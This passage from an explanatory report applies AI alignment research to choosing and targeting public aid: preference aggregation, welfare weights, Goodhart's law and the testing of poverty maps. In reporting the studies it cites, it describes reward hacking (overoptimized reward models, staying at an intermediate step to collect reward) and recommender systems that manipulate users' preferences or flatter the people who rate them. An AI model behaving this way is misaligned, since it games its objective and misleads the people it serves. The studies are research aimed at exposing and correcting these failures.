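Even if the district cares only about average utility, pooled comparisons can lead it to choose an option whose average is far below the best available. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by dividing the best achievable average by the average that a method actually achieves. Choosing water in the first village gives 0.74 / 0.60 = 1.23. A method's distortion is its worst-case ratio, the largest over all possible populations.

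They assume that people choose noisily, which helps because households with little at stake choose less consistently than those with a lot. If β is 5, group A's households choose water over the clinic only 62 per cent of the time, while group B's choose the clinic 92 per cent of the time. The clinic wins with 60 per cent of the answers. If β is 20, group A's households are more consistent, and water wins with 53 per cent.

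Noise doesn't solve the problem completely. Gölz and colleagues proved that, when there are many options and each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their answers then reveal less about how much they care.

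The population in the proof could easily be a district. Suppose 1 household in 100 has a utility of 1 for a clinic and 0 for everything else. The other 99 have a utility of 0 for the clinic and 0.004 for every other project. With β = 5, the answers to every question split almost exactly evenly, so any method can only guess, even though the clinic's average utility is 2.5 times that of any other project. The household that needs the clinic can't show how much it needs it, because its answer to each comparison counts only once, however serious the need.

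A voting rule called maximal lotteries always achieves the minimum possible distortion. It picks an option, or a random draw among several, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any rival. The ordinary pooled model does worse for large β, where its distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum. For β = 10, Gölz and colleagues prove only that its distortion is at most 25.

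The gap widens when AI developers require a trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do. Under this limit, the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning from human feedback, a version of maximal lotteries for AI training, keeps the same guarantee as before. RLHF does badly because it fits the most frequent comparisons best. If surveyors mostly asked residents to compare each project with a hospital that the district can't afford, the fitted scores could put the water point and the clinic in the wrong order.

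These results are about averages, and a good average can still leave a group with nothing. If the households in the first village always choose what is best for them, maximal lotteries picks water, as the majority does. Gölz and colleagues also assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which already involves comparing people, since it limits how much anyone can have at stake.

### Inferring welfare weights from a programme in Mexico

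Officials who would rather not set the weights themselves could try to copy them from an existing programme. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) shows how to do this. Its method resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that it explains a government's decision about who gets aid first.

In the earlier example, a grant would raise a poorer household's consumption by 20 and a richer one's by 40. If a programme's only aim is to raise consumption and it still puts the poorer household first, it is acting as if a unit of consumption for that household were worth at least twice as much as a unit for the richer one. This multiple is a welfare weight. The analyst therefore has to know how much each household would gain before she can infer the weight the programme gives each one.

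Björkegren and colleagues applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20). Its administrators had randomly chosen 320 villages to join in 1998 and 186 to wait until 2000. By comparing the two sets of villages, the researchers estimated how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. They then looked for the weights that best explained how the programme had ranked 7,767 households, using the formula

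value of paying a household = its welfare weight × (weighted sum of its gains + a fixed value for being paid at all)

PROGRESA gave indigenous households much higher priority than others with similar incomes, family sizes and education. But indigenous households also gained more from the money. Adjusted for this larger gain, the programme's implied welfare weight for them was about 17 per cent lower than for other households. The implied weights were higher for poorer, larger and less educated households.

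In 2023 the researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents about whom a programme like PROGRESA should favour. The median answer gave indigenous households about 7 per cent more weight than others. Residents also put more weight on children's health than the programme had. PROGRESA's revised scoring formula, introduced in 2003, implied a weight for indigenous households very close to the one residents gave.

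The method recovers the designers' values because their decisions are its only evidence about priorities. Residents' values affect the result only if the designers considered them. If a programme had neglected a minority, the method would produce a low weight for that minority, and a district that copied the weights would continue the neglect.

The implied weights may not even reflect the designers' values. PROGRESA's staff first classified households as poor or not by income, then used a proxy means test to approximate that classification, so some of the weights may be unintended by-products of the test. The designers may also have been wrong about who would gain most, as Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge. To separate weights from gains, the researchers also had to assume that some household details, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affect how much a household gains but not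 how much weight it receives.

The method is more useful for checking a plan than for copying one. Before the district adopts a formula, an analyst could tell officials and residents what weights it implies and ask whether they accept those weights. She could also start with a set of values and work out which households would get priority under them. In PROGRESA's case, a programme designed only to increase school attendance would have given priority to richer households, which few supporters of schooling would have expected.

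### Rules that players prefer

Researchers can ask the people affected which rule they prefer, instead of inferring values from officials' decisions. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) did this with a game in which players paid money into a shared fund and a redistribution rule determined how much each got back. Each group played several ten-round games, each with a different rule.

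One rule split the fund equally, which gave players an incentive to keep their money, and they contributed less and less. If four players share a fund that grows by 60 per cent, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, and she gets her share of the others' money whether or not she contributes. Two other rules, which the researchers called libertarian and liberal egalitarian, tied payments to contributions in different ways. The researchers then asked whether an AI system could design a rule that people would prefer to all three.

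Players experienced each rule before judging it, which makes their opinions more informative than answers about an imaginary programme. But they couldn't change the game, the amounts they started with or the three rules used for comparison. Testing rules by what most people prefer has the same weakness as a vote, because group A in the village could prefer a rule simply because it favours group A.

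### An AI mediator for group discussions

AI can also help people look for a position they share. Tessler and colleagues describe a system for this, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a group write their opinions on a social or political question, and a language model drafts a statement for the whole group. The members criticise the draft, and the model revises it. The researchers trained the model on people's ratings so that it would write statements that groups approved of.

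Researchers tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people from the United Kingdom. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups were less divided after discussions with the AI mediator, but not after discussions without a mediator. The results were similar in a citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the UK population.

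A 56 per cent preference for the AI is a modest advantage. The AI presented the majority's position better than the human mediators did, but did not differ significantly from them in how well it included the minority's. It might therefore represent Group B no better than a person would. People can also approve a statement because it avoids the choice. Both groups could endorse "our village needs better health", but that would not help the officials choose between water and a clinic.

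Participants could change a statement's wording but apparently not its subject. The assembly discussed the same topics as the earlier groups, so the researchers seem to have supplied the questions. Later commentary has been cautious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* points out that few studies have tested how well language models support deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. Those relationships matter in a village, where neighbours must go on living together after the decision.

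### Principles from 1,002 Americans

Polis, an online platform for large discussions, lets participants set more of the agenda. They submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used Polis to write a constitution for a language model, a list of principles that guide its training. The project was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project.

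The participants were 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had caused problems with the data in a pilot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

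Polis groups people who vote alike, and here it found two groups. It then scores each statement for group-aware consensus by multiplying together the estimated shares of people in each group who agree with it. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If everyone in the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 90 per cent support overall and scores 0.70. A statement with 86 per cent support in the larger group and 85 per cent in the smaller has less support overall but scores 0.73. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so they would have included only the second statement.

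The score gives a small group the same power to block a statement as a large one, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 legal paper, oversimplifies when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But a minority too small or scattered for Polis to identify as a group can still lose to the majority. The number of groups also affects the score. If 85 per cent of each group agrees, the score is about 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five.

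Suppose each household in the village agrees to any project worth at least 0.5 to it. Water scores 0 because nobody in group B agrees to it, while the clinic and cash both score 1. Using this score protects group B but doesn't identify which of the other two projects to fund. Huang and colleagues had the same difficulty. They selected each principle separately and left the model to handle conflicts between them. They acknowledge that handling these conflicts will need much more human input.

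Researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, though the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow particular principles.

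Participants had real influence over the agenda, since they could add principles nobody at Anthropic had thought of, but the researchers still had a lot of control. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion and decided which submissions were relevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's, and participants did not choose the scoring rule.

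### Constitutions written by communities

The Collective Intelligence Project later built a tool that lets any group write its own constitution in the same way. A language model then drafts an answer to each question, checks the draft against the group's principles and revises it, without further training. The project's *Community Models* describes trials with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian social media influencers, and Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison sentences.

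All three groups finished their constitutions and got a working chatbot, but their members didn't use the chatbots much. According to the organisation, this is because people use chatbots alone, for their own tasks, and can get most of what they want by wording their requests carefully. It also found that people tend to propose abstract values before concrete needs, and that they can easily agree on "be fair" without agreeing on what a chatbot should do differently. Not all of the 22 published models listed in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* represent a community. Some are based on quotations from the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch.

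Members of Second Life Project wrote the principles in its constitution, which tells the chatbot always to recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. They also knew that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what they hear, which makes some standard advice risky for people on parole. The organisation thinks outside experts would probably have missed such needs.

It concludes that communities should write rules for systems that make decisions affecting all their members, such as one that decides which patients a hospital treats first. A district's choice between water, a clinic and cash is such a decision, but the trials tested only personal chatbots. No group in the trials had to divide a budget that was too small for everyone.

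## When the measure stands in badly for wellbeing

A fair rule for combining people's needs will still misdirect a budget if its inputs measure the wrong thing. Even a proxy that closely tracked need in last year's survey may stop doing so once funding depends on it.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. People usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises all four, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains some of them in more detail.

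One problem is selection on noise. Every proxy contains some error, and the villages with the highest scores tend to be those whose errors pushed their scores up. If surveyors happened to visit a village in the week its pump broke, it may rank first in need of water even though its water is clean and plentiful for the rest of the year.

A proxy can also fail in extreme cases, where its usual link with need no longer holds. In most villages, families who buy little food are short of it. But the village that buys the least may consist of farmers who grow everything they eat, and a model that ranks villages by low food spending will rank it as the neediest.

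Officials may also mistake a sign of wellbeing for a cause of it. Families with metal roofs tend to be better off. If the district gives every family a metal roof, poverty as estimated by its proxy means test will fall, even though people eat no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mistake in training language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward function may learn to score long answers highly. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

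Finally, people may game the measure, as when a family hides its fridge before the surveyor arrives.

A measure can stand in badly for wellbeing even when the thing it measures leads to wellbeing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which a system earns a large reward for reaching a goal and a small one for reaching a step on the way. After the system reaches the goal, it earns little for a long time, so it earns the most by staying at the step. Suppose a clinic gets 100 points for curing a patient and 5 points for each month of treatment. It will score more by treating her for three years (180 points) than by curing her straight away.

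### Choosing the neediest 1 per cent

Suppose a country has 10,000 villages and enough money for 100 water points. Officials score every village on a proxy and choose the top 1 per cent. Assume that proxy scores and true need together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chosen villages then have an average proxy score of 2.67, and their average need is

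average need = (correlation between proxy and need) × (average proxy score)

If the correlation is 0.6, average need among the chosen villages is 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.60. If the correlation is 0.2, average need is 0.53.

| Correlation with need | Average need, top 10% | Average need, top 1% | Share of the top 1% with below-average need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.75 | 2.67 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.60 | 3% |
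| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 29% |

Even the weak proxy does better than a lottery, which would choose villages with an average need of 0. But it achieves only a fifth of what a perfect measure would, and nearly 30 of the 100 water points go to villages better off than average.

Goodhart's law is mild here because higher scores still mean greater need on average, even though the proxy exaggerates how needy the chosen villages are. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this form of the problem is the easiest to correct, because a statistician who knows how unreliable a proxy is can shrink the scores toward the average accordingly, as partial pooling does. Shrinking every score by the same fraction doesn't change the villages' ranking. The ranking changes only if some scores are more reliable than others, for example because surveyors interviewed 250 people in one village and ten in another.

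Officials who don't correct for noise may also overestimate what their projects achieved. If the errors are independent from year to year and the correlation is 0.6, the 100 villages will score only 0.96 on average the following year (0.6 × 1.60), even if nobody builds anything. Someone who had built the water points could easily take the whole fall from 2.67 to 0.96 as proof that the water points worked.

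Occasional huge errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, some survey forms might be missing a decimal point, turning a 2.5-hour walk to the well into a 25-hour one. The villages that only just make the list may really have long walks, while nearly all of those at the very top are there because of typing errors. Checking the highest scores by hand before spending money can catch these errors.

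### Objectives that leave something out

An error-free proxy can still omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. An AI system has an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and it keeps increasing that objective for as long as it can. Cutting the omitted attributes doesn't lower the objective, and it frees resources for the attributes that are included.

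They proved that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The harm from this could be small. But the person's utility will eventually fall below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes, if two conditions hold:

1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (In mathematical terms, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set, which is closed and bounded.)
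2. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious harm.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the first condition to hold. If each further unit of an attribute adds less utility than the last for the resources it takes, trades that were worthwhile at the start stop being worthwhile. The result doesn't depend on which algorithm the system uses.

A public budget partly fits the model. Suppose the district has 90 units to divide between clinics, water and home visits to frail old people, and the benefit of each is the square root of the money spent on it. A system counts only the benefits of clinics and water.

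| Clinics | Water | Home visits | Benefit the system counts | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 6.3 | 14.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

The system helps at first, because the district was spending too much on home visits. Once spending passes an even split, the benefit the system counts keeps rising, but the total benefit falls and ends below where it began. Officials who watched only the counted benefit would see steady progress.

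The loss stops at 13.4, however, because spending can't go below zero. The second condition therefore depends on what happens to people when the district stops funding a service. Residents will be annoyed if it stops repairing street lights, but some will die if it stops delivering grain in a famine, and no number of clinics will make up for that. Real budgets are also harder to change than the one in the model, because staff have contracts, the law may require minimum spending on schools, and angry residents can vote. The theorem is a good guide to which way an incomplete objective pushes a budget, but a poor guide to how far the budget will move.

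### Medical costs as a measure of illness

American health systems use commercial software to find patients who need extra help. One widely used product covers 70 million patients a year, according to slides in SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared this product's risk scores with signs of how ill patients were, such as their number of active chronic conditions. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

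The fault lay in the target variable. The software accurately predicted the future cost of a patient's care, but Black patients have worse access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but one costs $10,000 a year because she sees her doctors often, and the other costs $6,000 because he can't get time off work. A perfect prediction of cost ranks her above him. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not reveal the problem.

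Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the software selected for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* calculates that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5 per cent, though this is not the measured effect of retraining the software on a new target. Predicting illness instead of cost should also raise the share, since the two patients in the example would then get the same score. The size of the increase depends on how well illness can be measured, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor also gets few diagnoses. The district would have the same difficulty with the hill village across the river, whose sick residents appear in neither the clinic's accounts nor its medical records.

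### Engagement as a measure of what people want

Social media companies can count clicks much more easily than they can find out what was worth reading. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied Twitter, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Users answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

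The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to people on the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers with a worse opinion of the other side (by 0.17). Users wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06), and wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer.

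One explanation is the theory of inconsistent preferences, which Kleinberg and colleagues have analysed mathematically. It holds that people make some choices on impulse and others after reflection, and that engagement mostly measures the impulsive ones. For example, a betting shop might be full every night even though most of its customers wish it would close. A system that learned from attendance would recommend opening another. The noisy-choice model can't correct for this because it treats mistakes as random, whereas impulses repeatedly push a person in the same direction.

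Some political bias, though, seems to be part of what people want on reflection, not just on impulse. Milli and colleagues took the twenty or so tweets collected for each user and re-ranked them by what the user said she wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was about as hostile towards the other side as the algorithm's selection. In another version, they ranked the less hostile tweet higher when a user wanted two tweets equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

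These rankings could use only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered just over two weeks.

### Changing one's answers, or one's phone use

People sometimes misreport what they own to qualify for benefits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an experiment in Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census caused people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey. The Indonesian study's title, *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, suggests that the researchers thought the overall damage was small. It was larger in Colombia. After local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes, manipulation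 of the scores came to the equivalent of 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. There were also stories of families hiding their possessions and lending one another children.

Björkegren and colleagues then tested whether a model could allow in advance for people gaming it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded when they called and texted, but not what they said. In some weeks the app paid people to change one habit, such as sending more texts, so the researchers could see how easily people changed it. In other weeks it offered up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) to anyone whose phone use looked like that of a high earner.

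The standard model rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts, a pattern it had learned from ordinary weeks. The researchers assumed that the inconvenience of changing a habit grows with the square of the change. Under this assumption, a person will change a habit by

change = (reward per unit) / (cost of changing it)

Under the standard model, each text not sent was worth 0.395 cents. The estimated cost for texts was 0.035, so people would be expected to send 0.395 / 0.035 = 11 fewer a week. Each call was worth 0.625 cents but had a cost of 0.591, so people would be expected to make only one more. The manipulation-proof model therefore cut the weight on outgoing texts to 0.107 cents, which left people much less to gain by sending fewer, and kept most of the weight on calls.

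The robust model did better than the standard one when participants could see the scoring rule. Its typical error was $4.31, compared with $4.93 for the standard model, across guesses about income, intelligence and how active people were on their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) updates the analysis and estimates that revealing the rule made the standard models 23 per cent less accurate and the robust ones 9.3 per cent less accurate. The robust models therefore reduced the loss of accuracy by 59 per cent, although the margin of error runs from about 22 to 96 per cent.

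Both kinds of model were poor at identifying high earners, since phone habits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can resist gaming than that this model was useful. It also rewarded people for looking rich, whereas an aid programme rewards them for looking poor. Looking poor may be even easier, since people can appear poorer to a model like the one in Bangladesh by buying five small top-ups instead of one large one.

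A person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability also found it 2.5 times as easy to game the measure as a person at the 10th. If the district's formula leaked, money would move towards people who are quick with a phone, and a widow who has never sent a text would probably lose out.

### Systems that change what people want

People who game a measure are trying to influence the system, but the system can also influence people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom a recommender system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first Bob would rate a conspiracy video at −100. Watching it changes his views, and he then rates each further conspiracy video at +100. Over three videos his ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the sum will convert him, although he would have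 objected beforehand.

A district that aimed to raise residents' satisfaction could find it cheaper to tell a village every week that its neighbours have worse water than to repair the village's well.

The obvious solutions all have drawbacks. Judging everything by Bob's original views protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he already believes in conspiracies, it will keep him that way even when he begins to have doubts. Judging by his final views gives the system more freedom to manipulate him, since his earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this second approach, because people rate an answer after it may have flattered or misled them.

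Another idea is to stop the system from planning ahead. This rules out slow manipulation but encourages clickbait, which gets attention immediately but loses trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to what would have happened without the system, so in Bob's case the system would do nothing.

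Part of the difficulty is that manipulation and education can produce the same ratings. Suppose parents resent a nurse's first visit about vaccination but are glad of every later one. Their ratings follow the same pattern as Bob's, yet most people would approve of the nurse. The difference is that a vaccine protects the child whatever the parents think of it. This is a good reason to focus on needs that someone can check without asking for an opinion, at least where such needs are at stake.

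Carroll and colleagues built these examples to expose flaws in objectives, so they don't show how often real systems change people's preferences.

### Better measures, and more of them

The health software and Twitter's algorithm both had poor targets when better ones were available. Illness is a better measure of need than cost, and what people say they want reflects their considered wishes better than what they click on. Both alternatives have flaws, as the missing diagnoses and the political bias show, but a district that can choose its target will usually gain more from picking a better one than from predicting a poor one more accurately.

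It could also combine several proxies, which reduces noise if their errors differ. If two proxies each correlate 0.6 with need and have unrelated errors, their average correlates 0.73. Average need in the top 1 per cent of villages then rises from 1.60 to 1.94. But proxies often share errors, for example when they all come from a survey that missed remote households. If the errors correlate at 0.5, two proxies raise average need only to 1.74, and adding more proxies of this kind could never raise it above 1.94. A laboratory test of the water is therefore likely to add more than extra survey questions.

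Adding measures can do harm where officials take bribes. Björkegren and colleagues cite 2013 work by Niehaus and others, which found that extra poverty indicators can make targeting worse because eligibility becomes harder to verify. A longer list also doesn't guarantee safety, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies however many attributes the objective counts, as long as it leaves one out. It makes sense to track a few measures without including them in the formula, since nobody has a reason to game a measure the formula doesn't use.

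Of these remedies, planning for gaming has the best recent field evidence, though the 2025 figures come from an experiment that researchers began designing in 2017. It slightly reduces accuracy when nobody is gaming. In ordinary weeks, the robust models' error was $3.75, compared with $3.70 for the standard models. A district may not need weeks of experiments to find out which habits are easy to change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how hard it would be for the Kenyan participants to change their habits. The predicted difficulty had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty, although the forecasters expected the changes to be easier than they were.

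Keeping the formula secret is easier. Kenyan participants who were told to act like high earners, but not told the formula, often changed their habits in the wrong direction. But secrecy stops working once somebody leaks the formula, and a family refused aid can reasonably ask why.

### Holding back, and asking

Some researchers would limit how hard a system optimizes its measure. This doesn't help with ordinary noise, because the top 1 per cent of villages on the measure are still needier than the top 10 per cent. It helps more where the measure breaks down in extreme cases or leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an incomplete objective does no harm if the system holds every omitted attribute at its present level. In the budget example, that would mean keeping home visits at 70. The old people would be protected, but the district would give up the gain from moving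 some of the money for visits to water and clinics, and the total would stay at 14.7. Someone also has to know which attributes the objective omits.

Regular review does better in theory. People set the objective to whatever would bring the most benefit per unit of money at the time, let the system work for a while, then reconsider the objective. At the start, an extra unit spent on clinics or water adds about 0.16 to total benefit, while taking it from home visits loses only 0.06. At the even split, an extra unit adds the same benefit in all three, so the officials stop or choose a new objective, and the district keeps the full benefit of 16.4.

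Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee depends on the system changing things slowly between reviews, wasting nothing, and leaving people able to change its objective. If the system could waste resources without limit, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. An annual budget probably changes things slowly enough. It is harder to notice when home visits have fallen too low, because people too frail to leave the house are unlikely to come to a meeting and complain.

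Russell proposes a system that is uncertain about its goal, and so would ask before each step instead of waiting for a review. The case for this design is still largely theoretical, and the design has two weaknesses here. The system can be uncertain only between the possibilities its designers gave it, so if those are water and a clinic, it will never ask about funeral debts. It may also have influenced the answers it gets. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining on fresh feedback won't necessarily help Bob, since after his conversion he will ask for more conspiracy videos. Similarly, villagers who have been told for a year how lucky they are may say that their water is fine, so the district should test the water as well.

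## Testing whether the inferred needs are right

An official deciding whether to approve a system that infers needs should run the cheap tests first, because a system that fails on survey data isn't worth a field trial. She should also write down what counts as failure before she sees any results, so that she isn't tempted to accept a poor score afterwards.

### Held-out communities

The first test uses communities that the developers kept out of training. It can show whether the patterns a model has learned hold in places it has no data about.

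Developers often test a model on a random sample of people or villages, which is an easier test to pass than one on an area left out of the training data. Suppose two villages drink from the same spring, which dries up every March. If one village is in the training data and the other is in the test, the model can get the second right by predicting the same need as for the first. It can do this without having learned anything about why villages run short of water, and it would then be no help in a valley that nobody had surveyed.

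Holding out whole regions prevents this, because most of a test village's neighbours are then missing from the training data too. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) scores models with and without holding out regions, and uses the gap between the scores to measure how much a model relies on nearby places. *CITYREP* (2026) compared models of cities and found that how the data is split can change which model looks best. An official choosing between two companies could therefore pick the wrong one.

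Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, measured the effect in Sri Lanka. They used phone records and satellite data from 2013 to find the poorest of the country's 13,985 smallest administrative units, as ranked by an index of housing and possessions from the 2012 census. With a random split, their model found 87.0 per cent of the poorest quarter of units. When they kept all the units in each larger division together, it found 82.9 per cent. When they held out a whole province at a time, it found 94 per cent of the poorest quarter in Western Province but only 46 per cent in Northern Province, where choosing at random would have found 25 per cent.

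Some statisticians think holding out regions can make a test too hard. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) describes this dispute and argues that the test should match the places where people will use the model. If the district only wants to fill in gaps between surveyed villages, a random split of villages may be fair. If it is buying a model built elsewhere, the test should hold out whole districts. Someone must also know the right answers in the new place, and nobody knew them when researchers moved the cooking-game agents to new kitchens.

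The system fails the test if it does no better in held-out regions than a rule that costs nothing to use, such as ranking villages by their distance from the road. If it fails in only one region, the official can approve it for the others.

### How much 5,000 interviews are worth

A company may say that it tested its system on 5,000 people. If they live in only 20 communities, the test is much smaller than it sounds, because neighbours share wells, roads and employers and so tend to give similar answers. Statisticians measure this similarity by the within-community correlation, the share of all the variation in answers that lies between communities. If it is ρ and there are m people from each community, then

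equivalent number of independent people = total interviewed / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 250 people from each community and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 249 × 0.1 = 25.9, so 5,000 people give as much information as about 193 independent ones. An estimate that half of people lack safe water would have a margin of error of 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all 5,000 people were independent.

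| People interviewed | Communities | People in each | Equivalent independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20 | 250 | 193 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 2,500 | 199 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 25 | 735 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 25 | 1,471 |

Interviewing ten times as many people in the same 20 communities adds almost no information, while interviewing half as many people across 100 communities provides nearly four times the information.

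The number of held-out communities matters for the same reason. If a system fails in half of all villages and is tested in four picked at random, it has a 1 in 16 chance of passing in all four. If it fails in a tenth of villages and is tested in 20, it has a 12 per cent chance of passing in all of them. An official should therefore ask about the number of communities in the test before the number of people.

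### Prediction intervals

The next test is whether the system's stated uncertainty is right. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. If a system gives 90 per cent intervals for 100 villages, about 90 of those intervals should contain the true value. A system that meets this standard is calibrated.

In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on satellite images to predict average household assets, on a scale from 0 to 100, in about 68,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. They tested it on neighbourhoods far enough from the training ones that the images did not overlap. The model explained 75 per cent of the variation in wealth, which is near the top of the range for such maps. But its 90 per cent intervals contained the true value only 79.5 per cent of the time.

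They corrected the intervals with a method called conformal prediction, which a district could also use:

1. Survey some villages that played no part in training.
2. Record how far each true value falls outside its interval. If the interval is 20 to 40 and the truth is 45, the miss is 5. A truth of 30 counts as −10, because it is 10 inside the nearer end.
3. Sort the misses from smallest to largest. With 19 villages and a target of 90 per cent, take the 18th.
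4. Add that number to both ends of every new interval. If it is 4, an interval of 20 to 40 becomes 16 to 44.

After this correction, the African intervals contained the true value 90.0 per cent of the time, but their median width was 28.7 points. An interval that wide around the average runs from neighbourhoods with few durable goods to ones where households own televisions and fridges. A model can therefore explain most of the variation across a continent and still give only a rough estimate for one village.

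A district often needs to know only whether a village falls below a line. With the line set at 20 points, the model's best estimates wrongly placed 20 per cent of the poor neighbourhoods above it and 13 per cent of the others below it. Pettersson and colleagues then added an "indeterminate" category and corrected for each type of error separately. This held both error rates to 5 per cent and still classified 69 per cent of neighbourhoods as above or below the line.

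They suggest sending surveyors only to the indeterminate places. In simulations of 17 countries, this delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than surveying everywhere or giving to everyone. The gain depends heavily on the budget, though. They set the budget at exactly the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a full survey would have left nothing to give away. With ten times the budget, a full survey would use only a tenth of the money, and a method that reached every eligible neighbourhood could deliver at most about 11 per cent more aid than the full survey.

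The correction works only if the surveyed villages resemble the ones where the district will use the system, so Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each region. It also works only on average, so an overall figure of 90 per cent could mean that the intervals contain the truth in 95 per cent of 80 lowland villages but only 70 per cent of 20 hill villages. To limit wrongly cleared villages to 5 per cent, the district must also survey about 20 villages that really are below the line.

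The system fails this test if its intervals miss too often even after correction, or if they are so wide that surveyors would have to visit nearly every village anyway.

### Scoring the decision instead of the correlation

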